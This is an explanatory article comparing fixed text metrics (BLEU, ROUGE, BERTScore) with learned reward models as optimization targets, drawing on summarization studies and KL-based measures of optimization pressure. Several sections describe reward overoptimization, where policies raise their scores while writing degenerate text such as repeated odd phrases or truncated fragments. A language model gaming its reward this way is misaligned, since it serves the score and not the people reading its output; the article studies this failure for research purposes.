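# Why optimizing BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore stops improving text sooner than optimizing a learned reward

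## What do these scores measure, and how is optimization pressure counted?

Programs that write summaries, translations or answers are usually trained in two stages. They first learn to imitate text written by people. Developers then tune them to raise a score, assuming that higher-scoring text is better. Having people rate every output during tuning would be too expensive, so the score is a proxy that a computer can calculate quickly and that roughly tracks how people would have rated the text.

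Developers choose between two kinds of proxy. A fixed metric is a formula that measures how closely an output resembles a reference, which is a text that a person or a strong model wrote for the same input. The best known are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. A learned reward is a model trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict what people will like. Learned rewards are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

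Every proxy differs from human judgment somewhere, and enough optimization tends to exploit the difference. The text then gets worse while the score keeps improving. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. It seems to happen earlier with some proxies than with others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that optimizing ROUGE made summary quality peak sooner and at a lower level than optimizing reward models did. To interpret "sooner", we need to know what each score rewards and how to measure the amount of optimization applied to it.

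### BLEU and ROUGE: counting shared words

BLEU came out of machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, wanted a cheap stand-in for human judges, who could take weeks or months to assess a system. They counted n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with one or more reference translations. Plain counting invites an obvious trick. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", an output that repeats "the" seven times has a perfect word precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: a word earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any one reference, which cuts the precision to 2/7. The full formula is

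$$p_n=\frac{\text{clipped } n\text{-gram matches}}{n\text{-grams in the output}},\qquad \text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

$$BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where *c* is the length of the output and *r* that of the reference closest to it in length. The exponential part is a geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, deals with outputs that score well by hardly writing anything. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect one-word and two-word precision against a 16-word reference, but its brevity penalty is $e^{-7}$, less than a thousandth.

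Papineni and colleagues built BLEU to score whole test corpora and warned that its scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment, but optimization needs a score for each output. A short output may also share no four-word sequence with the reference, which makes its whole score zero because BLEU uses a geometric mean of the precisions for different sequence lengths. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models directly on BLEU and smoothed the precisions to avoid this.

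A perfect BLEU score is also a strange target, because even a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two in Papineni and colleagues' tests. Most of the gap between 0.35 and 1 comes from legitimate variation in wording, so a system that closed it would be reproducing particular references, not necessarily translating better.

ROUGE is the counterpart for summaries. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, turned the denominator around. BLEU divides by the n-grams in the output (precision), whereas ROUGE-N divides by those in the reference (recall), because a summary ought to cover what the reference covers:

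$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L drops the fixed n and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. With *m* words in the reference and *k* in the output,

$$R=\frac{LCS}{m},\qquad P=\frac{LCS}{k},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

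In ROUGE's F-measure, a very large β leaves only recall, which is how the summarization contests where ROUGE started out used it. Setting β = 1 gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The choice of β matters more when ROUGE is a training target than when it is only used for evaluation, because a model can raise recall just by writing longer outputs.

### The dog and the man

Take the reference "the dog bit the man" and two outputs, one false and one true. The scores below are F1 values.

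| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| a man was bitten by a dog | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

The false sentence contains all five reference words and three of the four reference bigrams ("the dog", "bit the", "the man"). Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the … bit the", three words of five. The true sentence shares only "man" and "dog" with the reference, which gives 2/5 recall, 2/7 precision and an F1 of 0.33. Those two words appear in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is one word. Standard BLEU without smoothing gives both sentences zero because neither shares a three-word run with the reference. BLEU computed only up to bigrams gives the false sentence 0.87 and the true one 0.

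Lin knew about this weakness. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score. Lin offered ROUGE-L as a partial remedy because it scores them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

Adding references helps with only half of the problem. With "a man was bitten by a dog" as a second reference, the true sentence gets a perfect score, but the false one keeps its ROUGE-1 of 1.0 because ROUGE takes the best score over the references. Word overlap does correlate with quality across many ordinary outputs. The example still matters because optimization favors any output that scores high, including unrepresentative ones.

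### BERTScore: matching meanings in context

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, went after the paraphrase problem. For the reference "people like foreign cars", they point out, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric runs both texts through a pretrained encoder, a neural network such as BERT that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference vectors and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for the output vectors, all scaled to length one so that the product of two is their cosine similarity:

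$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The matching is greedy, so several tokens can match the same token in the other text. Word order affects the matching only through the vectors, since "dog" before "bit" gets a different vector from "dog" after it.

BERTScore is somewhat better than BLEU or ROUGE-L at recognizing when reordered words change a sentence's meaning, but it is still far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the metrics identify paraphrases among sentence pairs built by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BLEU scored 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore about 0.69. On ordinary question pairs, the same metrics scored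 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76.

### Learned rewards

A reward model of the usual kind needs no reference. Stiennon and colleagues showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it on the comparisons. For a post *x*, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

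$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $r_\theta$ is the model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The squeezed difference is the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Training raises that probability for the choices people actually made. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

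In a test close to the dog-and-man one, they also reversed the participants' roles in reference summaries and checked which version scored higher. Their smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one (6.7 billion) did so 97.2% of the time. Learned rewards also have gaps. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in just 58.4% of cases.

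### What makes a metric "fixed"

Here, "fixed" means that a score was not fitted to human judgments, which is true of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. A reward model is not fixed in this sense, although it too stays unchanged while a policy (the text generator under optimization) trains against it. BERTScore is a partial exception because Zhang and colleagues used a translation evaluation dataset to help choose which layer of its encoder to use, though the encoder itself learned from plain text. Choosing one layer out of a couple of dozen gives human ratings very little influence on the score.

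Because a learned reward is trained, developers can retrain it once a policy has exposed its faults. Stiennon and colleagues did this, training their last reward models partly on comparisons of summaries that an earlier reward model had selected or that came from policies trained against it. With BLEU, developers can change little besides the references and the settings.

Learned translation metrics fall between the two groups. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classes BLEURT and COMET as supervised metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human quality scores but still compare the output with a reference. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design for long answers. Its metric, PrefBERT, reads a reference answer and a generated one, and was trained on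 ratings from 1 to 5.

| Score | Uses a reference | Reads the source or prompt | Fitted to human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | yes | no | no |
| BERTScore | yes | no | no (apart from the choice of layer) |
| BLEURT, PrefBERT | yes | no | yes |
| COMET | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward model of Stiennon and colleagues | no | yes | yes |

Replacing ROUGE with a reward model therefore both removes the reference and introduces human judgments. If the reward model does better, we can't tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible. The metrics in the middle rows can help separate the two effects.

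### Two ways to push

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs from a model, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change. Only the ranking of the candidates matters, so it makes no difference that ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 while a reward model's scores are unbounded. Stiennon and colleagues chose best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, to compare ROUGE with their reward models, and they name this insensitivity to scale as one of the method's advantages.

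Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the full reward is

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

with π the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. An output that the policy now writes far more readily than the starting model did has to earn the difference in reward. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of output, and it keeps outputs near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. Scale matters here, unlike in best-of-N. A β that is mild for a reward model whose scores spread over several points could swamp ROUGE, whose entire range is one point.

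Most of the experiments with reinforcement learning use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward to expect. Outputs that beat the prediction become more likely, those that fall short become less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a variant of PPO that does without the value function, as *RM-R1* (2025) explains. For each prompt it draws a group of outputs and measures each reward against the group:

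$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, a group whose BLEU scores differ by hundredths pushes the policy about as hard as one whose scores differ by tenths. Smoothing matters because a group in which every output scores zero provides no training signal. The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, but current practice varies, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits it.

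### Counting the pressure

The usual ruler is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from its starting model,

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero for an unchanged model. At 6.6 nats, a typical output of the optimized policy was some 750 times less likely under the starting model.

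For best-of-N there is a formula that needs no measurement:

$$KL=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL formula can be derived by replacing each output's score with its rank *u*, the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. For a single random draw, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest rank among N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density, which is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ under the same density is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$.

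| N | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 128 | 3.9 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |

Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats. The formula doesn't depend on the proxy, so best-of-N is a fair way to compare proxies. At N = 128, selecting with either ROUGE or a reward model applies 3.9 nats of optimization pressure. A proxy that "peaks sooner" is therefore one that peaks at a smaller N.

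The formula is an upper bound on the KL, though researchers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives it another way. The original derivation treats ranks as uniform, which requires that no two draws coincide. In the counterexample of Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N gets. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N, which is a fair assumption for whole summaries but a poor one for very short or nearly deterministic outputs. Tied scores also weaken the selection, and a metric that gives zero to many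 outputs will produce them.

KL is much less useful for comparing optimization pressure between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. Best-of-N stays near the starting model and its KL grows like log N, while in their PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that increase need not affect the score. One of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies had a KL of 250, which best-of-N would need roughly $e^{251}$ draws to reach.

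Optimization pressure can also be measured by the proxy score reached. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-N and PPO policies with equal average reward as similar in quality, even though the PPO policies had higher KL. Gao and colleagues also found the two methods more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL, though not identical. But the proxy score can't be used to compare pressure across different proxies, because ROUGE and reward-model scores have no common unit. A comparison between proxies therefore has to use the same optimization method for each and measure pressure by N, KL or training steps.

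### Three things "saturates" can mean

Papers use "saturates" to describe at least three different patterns in how a proxy score and human-judged quality change as optimization pressure increases.

- **Score saturation.** The proxy line climbs and goes flat. The optimizer can find nothing that scores higher, or started out near the top. The picture leaves the quality line open.
- **A quality plateau.** The proxy line keeps climbing while the quality line rises and then runs level. Further optimization wastes effort and does no harm.
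- **A quality peak.** The proxy line keeps climbing while the quality line rises, turns over and comes down. Everything to the right of the turn is overoptimization, and the policy may end up worse than it began.

Score saturation and damage to the text can each occur without the other. When Yan and colleagues trained translation models on BLEU, the score barely changed and the translations showed no sign of damage. They attributed the saturation to having already selected the starting models by BLEU. When they trained on BLEURT for English to German, the BLEURT score rose while translation quality collapsed. Someone watching only the score being optimized would have stopped the BLEU run and let the BLEURT run continue.

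A plateau and a gentle peak are hard to tell apart in practice because human judgments are expensive. A preference rate from 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, enough to hide a slow decline. The position of a peak is also separate from its height. Text optimized for one proxy can peak in quality early and still be better at that point than text optimized for a proxy that peaks late. The ROUGE result therefore has two parts, that quality peaks sooner and that the peak is lower.

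## What happened when people judged summaries selected by ROUGE and by reward models?

When people compared the selected summaries with the same human-written ones, summaries selected by reward models won more often than those selected by ROUGE. ROUGE's selections also started getting worse at a smaller N, the number of candidates to choose from. Stiennon and colleagues reported this in a single plot in a paper mainly about training summarizers on human feedback. How strong this evidence is depends on how they set up the comparison and how many judgments they collected for each point in the plot.

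### N summaries of one Reddit post

Reddit users often end a long post with a summary labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered a public collection of these posts down to 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The poster's summary was the only reference for each post. The researchers chose this dataset over the more common benchmark, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because copying a news article's first three sentences already makes a very good summary. Labelers even preferred those three sentences to the news references, which are themselves flawed.

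The experiment had three steps:

1. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to imitate the reference summaries, wrote N summaries of a post.
2. ROUGE or one of the reward models scored all N.
3. A labeler compared the top-scoring summary with the reference and chose the better one.

The percentage of times that labelers chose the model's summary is the measure of quality. N went up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats.

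The experiment compared ROUGE with three reward models. The paper's two main reward models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and were trained on about 65,000 human comparisons. The third was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on roughly 75% as much data.

OpenAI's web article *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 contractors as labelers and paid them by the hour. They judged how well a summary would inform someone who could read only the summary. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from close calls rather than careless labeling.

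### ROUGE peaked sooner and lower

Stiennon and colleagues report that quality "appears" to peak sooner under ROUGE than under any of the three reward models, and at a substantially lower preference rate. After the peak, the summaries ROUGE selected also got worse much faster. The text doesn't give the N or the preference rate at any curve's peak. The earlier reward model also beat ROUGE, so the reward models' advantage didn't depend on the last quarter of the training data.

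Summaries selected by ROUGE did worse than those selected by the reward models, even though ROUGE had an advantage. It scored candidates against the reference summary for the same post, which the labeler also used for comparison. The reward models scored candidates without the reference.

The reference summary limits what optimizing ROUGE can achieve. A summary that matched the reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, but labelers comparing the two could only call it a tie, equivalent to a 50% preference rate. Reward models don't have this limit. When Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.3B policy against their main 1.3B reward model, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time. Labelers gave the references a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7 only 23% of the time, so there was room to improve on them.

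A mediocre target could therefore explain some of the difference in height between the curves, but not the decline. If selecting by ROUGE only made the summaries more like an average human one, the preference rate should level off near 50%. Instead, labelers liked the selected summaries less as N grew, so the highest-scoring candidates must have been worse in some way that ROUGE doesn't measure.

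### How many judgments are behind each point

OpenAI released the project's human comparisons, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) counts them by the models that produced each pair. The list includes comparisons of reference summaries with best-of-N summaries selected by ROUGE and by the main reward models. These are apparently the judgments behind the plot, or most of them, as the entries stop at N = 1,024.

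| N | ROUGE | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Standard error for ROUGE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 48 | 47 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 113 | 124 | 92 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 55 | 61 | 47 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 525 | 467 | 436 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 262 | 231 | 218 | 3.1 |
| 512 | 438 | 439 | 497 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 219 | 218 | 247 | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated from the ROUGE counts, assuming a preference rate near 50%. At N = 64, the standard error of the difference between ROUGE and a reward model is about 3 points, so a substantial gap in preference rate would be clear. Differences are harder to detect at small N. With 55 judgments at N = 16 and 525 at N = 64, the preference rates would have to differ by about 14 points to show with confidence that quality had changed. If ROUGE peaks at a small N, the data can't locate the peak precisely.

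The evidence that ROUGE peaked lower is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much sooner it peaked. The released data provide another check on the decline, because they include direct comparisons by labelers of summaries selected by ROUGE at neighboring values of N. Huang and colleagues list 495 comparisons between N = 64 and N = 128, and 407 between N = 512 and N = 1,024.

### Agreement on single pairs

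Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each score was higher for the summary a labeler preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so a score couldn't do well just by being higher for summaries from a better model.

| Agreement with a labeler | Pairs from 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B human-feedback model |
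|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

On the supervised models' summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers only slightly more often than guessing would, and about as often as choosing the longer summary would. The larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with one another. The last column covers summaries from a policy trained with PPO against that same reward model. On those summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time.

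ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to 49.9% in the last column partly because the pairs were harder to tell apart. Agreement between labelers fell too, from 70.8% on the 6.7B supervised model to 60.4%, so their margin over chance halved. If ROUGE's margin had also halved, its agreement would have been about 53.5%. The standard errors are 2.1 points for ROUGE's 49.9% and 5.9 points for the labelers' 60.4%. ROUGE may have stopped tracking quality altogether, but the results are also compatible with a weak signal that shrank along with agreement between labelers.

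The drop isn't a case of overoptimizing ROUGE either, since nobody had optimized ROUGE to produce those summaries. If anything, the reward model was at a disadvantage, because PPO had already raised its scores for all of them.

ROUGE also misranked whole models. On Reddit posts, the human-feedback models got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models when both generated text without randomness, although labelers preferred the human-feedback summaries. On news articles, the human-feedback models transferred better than the supervised models trained on Reddit, according to both ROUGE scores and labelers' judgments. So ROUGE's misranking on Reddit posts doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of text.

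### The reward model broke down too

Optimizing against a reward model also improves summaries only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies against the earlier 1.3B reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' actual preferences fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that people tended to like the summaries it scored higher less.

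This curve probably rests on firmer data than the ROUGE one. Huang and colleagues list policies with KL distances of about 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260 nats, each with between 740 and 1,084 comparisons with references, so the standard errors are below 2 points. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. Further optimization pushed the policy toward scores that hardly any human-written summary in the dataset had reached, where the reward model had little basis for its predictions.

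At a KL of 250, the policy wrote bizarre summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a complaint about a "policy" that the poster wanted to change. Summaries of very different posts used the same odd phrases, such as "stubbornly postponees" and "reasonable compromise offer???", and many ended in "pls halp". They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but not in normal English, and their tone was the same whether the post was about a broken fridge or a breakup.

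The same earlier reward model appears in the best-of-N comparison, where, under selection of up to 6.6 nats, it kept improving summaries for longer than ROUGE did. It still failed badly when PPO optimized against it far enough. The paper has no matching PPO curve for ROUGE, so only the best-of-N results allow a fair comparison of the two.

### What else could explain the gap?

The reward models learned from the same pool of labelers who scored the results, so any peculiar taste in that pool would help the reward models but not ROUGE. The labelers tended to favor longer summaries, for example. OpenAI reports that the trained policies' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed, and that correcting for length reduced the 6.7B policy's preference rate from 70% to 65%. Stiennon and colleagues published that correction for the trained policies but not for the best-of-N curves.

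Shared taste could make the reward models' curves look higher than they would if outsiders had judged the summaries. It doesn't explain ROUGE's decline well, because people from the same pool judged the summaries selected by ROUGE at both small and large N. The pool's standards also seem fairly ordinary, since its choices closely matched the researchers' own.

The reward models had a chance to learn from earlier mistakes because their training data included optimized summaries. Adding up the sources of the main models' training data shows that roughly 24,000 of the 65,000 comparisons include a summary produced by best-of-N or PPO. Some of those summaries had been selected from 512 samples from the same supervised model that Stiennon and colleagues used in the comparison with ROUGE. Labelers had in effect already judged the kind of summary that best-of-N selects when N is large.

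The earlier reward model is a partial control for this. It wasn't trained on any summaries from that supervised model, yet ROUGE still peaked sooner and lower. But about 9,000 of its 47,000 comparisons included optimized summaries from older models. A reward model trained only on unoptimized summaries would make a cleaner comparison with ROUGE, but the plot doesn't include one. So the learned reward may have done better partly because people can correct it, and not only because its first version is better than ROUGE.

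Best-of-N selection can only return summaries that the supervised model would have written anyway, if rarely. It can't teach the model a new way of writing, as PPO did in the gymnastics example, so it is surprising that selecting by ROUGE went wrong at all. Because the experiment tested only selection, it can't establish what a policy trained on ROUGE would do. Training might lead to worse ways of collecting matching words, or a KL penalty might keep the policy close enough to the supervised model to prevent much damage.

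The comparison covers only one task, one base model and very short texts, with a single reference for each post. With several references, ROUGE would have depended less on one poster's wording. ROUGE was also the only fixed metric in the plot, so extending the result to BLEU or BERTScore requires other evidence.

### Reviewers' doubts and later replications

The main objection came up before publication, in the public NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). The first reviewer found ROUGE's weakness plausible but complained that the paper hadn't tested it. If reinforcement learning on ROUGE worked about as well, the reviewer argued, human feedback would be pointless. The reviewer added that the new models scored well both with people and on ROUGE, which might mean that the two are correlated.

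The agreement results answer the last point reasonably well. Two metrics can both give a good model high scores and still rank its summaries differently. The reviewer raised the paper's rating from 6 to 7 after the authors replied, writing that they had dealt with one of the major concerns. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended acceptance for the strong empirical results, despite little technical novelty, and asked the authors to bring important results forward from the long appendix. The ROUGE curve is in the main text of the final paper. Still, best-of-N is only a substitute for the experiment the reviewer described, and the final paper includes no policy trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE.

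Huang and colleagues independently replicated the reward-model part of the work, rebuilding the training pipeline with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 instead of people to judge the summaries, and it chose those from their best 6.9B policy over the references nearly 80% of the time.

They also ran into overoptimization unintentionally. Two of their 1B training runs reached KL distances of around 50 and 85 nats. These runs received more reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model was already weak, since the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of ordinary pairs, which is worse than chance. These runs therefore show how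 a learned reward can fail, but they are weak evidence of how soon a better one would.

Huang and colleagues used ROUGE only to evaluate their supervised models. No known published study has repeated the best-of-N curve for ROUGE, so the finding that summary quality peaks sooner when selecting by ROUGE than by a reward model still rests on the 2020 experiment.

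## Do policies trained on each reward follow the same pattern in summaries and long answers?

Policies follow the same pattern only partly across the two tasks. Summarizers trained mainly on ROUGE wrote worse summaries than before training, which fits the best-of-N result. But in a 2025 experiment with long answers, a 3-billion-parameter model stayed about as good after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. Among the reward-trained models in that experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to one trained on a learned reward.

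Training results are harder to interpret than best-of-N curves. Most researchers rate a policy only before and after training, so they can show that quality fell but not when. If a policy ends up worse than it started, its quality peaked before the end of training, possibly at the start.

### Training on ROUGE in 2017 and 2019

The early experiments used small recurrent networks, a design older than today's pretrained language models. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first taught such a network to imitate the reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article *x*, the model wrote one summary $y^s$ by sampling from its predicted word probabilities and another, $\hat y$, by always taking the most probable word. With *r* for the ROUGE-L score, the loss was

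$$L_{rl}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},x)$$

Minimizing this makes the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other one, and less probable if it scored lower. The loss has no KL penalty. A second version of the training kept the imitation loss $L_{ml}$ alongside the reward:

$$L_{mixed}=\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

The value of γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so 0.9984 doesn't mean that imitation had little influence. Five crowd workers then gave each model's summaries of 100 articles separate scores from 1 to 10 for how well written they were and how well they captured the important parts.

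Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues repeated the ROUGE-L training with a different network on the same news data (*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, 2019). Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles on the same two scales. The table gives both sets of results. Ratings are comparable only within a study because the raters and articles differed.

| Study | Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
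|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Imitation only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| 2017 | Imitation and ROUGE-L | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| 2017 | ROUGE-L only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| 2019 | Imitation only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| 2019 | Mixed reward, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| 2019 | Mixed reward, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| 2019 | ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |

In both studies, the model with the highest ROUGE-L was the least readable by a wide margin. For one of the 2017 articles, about the racing driver Jenson Button, the ROUGE-trained model's summary began with sensible sentences and ended in fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-only model's more readable summary scored 41.6. The most common fault Paulus and colleagues saw was short, truncated sentences toward the end. When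 they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

In the 2017 results, ratings seem to rise and then fall as ROUGE-L increases. A gain of 1.4 points in ROUGE-L came with slightly better ratings, and a gain of 3.6 points came with much worse ones. But the model with the smaller gain was trained with a different loss, not just for less time, and Paulus and colleagues give no error bars for its small lead over imitation. The drop in ratings for the model with the larger gain is too big to doubt.

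Keeping some imitation in the loss doesn't reliably prevent the loss of readability, although it appeared to in 2017. Scialom and colleagues used a mixed loss in all their runs, and readability under the ROUGE-L reward still fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Checking ROUGE-2 might have exposed the problem in that run, since it fell from 17.78 to 16.30 while ROUGE-L rose. The same check would not have helped in 2017, when training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-2 as well.

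The mixed rewards in the 2019 study fall between a fixed metric and a learned reward. Scialom and colleagues combined ROUGE-L with two scores from a question-answering model. They blanked out names in the article to make questions, then had the model answer them from the summary alone. One score is the probability that the model gave to the right answer ($QA_{conf}$), and the other is the word overlap between its answer and the right one ($QA_{F}$). A regression on the human ratings from 2017 supplied the weights:

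$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L}+2.27\,QA_{conf}+0.64\,QA_{F}$$

This formula gives ROUGE-L 23% of the total weight. Training on it raised relevance and left readability almost unchanged. When the researchers weighted the three scores equally, which raised ROUGE-L's share to a third, readability fell by more than a point. Even this modest shift toward ROUGE-L did noticeable harm, although it also took weight away from $QA_{conf}$, the score that had tracked readability best.

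The ROUGE-L run is harder to compare with the other two. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for the mixed rewards. If they kept the 2017 value of 0.9984 for ROUGE-L, that run was under much less pressure to produce ordinary prose, which would account for part of the collapse.

### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

A cleaner comparison is to train the same summarizer on each reward and have people rate both results. Böhm, Gao and colleagues did this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), with a reward learned from an existing set of human ratings. The set covers 500 news articles with five summaries each, including the reference, and five crowd workers rated each summary. The researchers ran the article and the summary through BERT and trained a small network on top to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. On held-out articles, the learned reward, which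 doesn't use the reference, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

Their summarizer came from Chen and Bansal's *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018). One part picks sentences from the article and another rephrases them. Reinforcement learning trains only the first part, so the reward influences which sentences it picks but not how the second part rephrases them.

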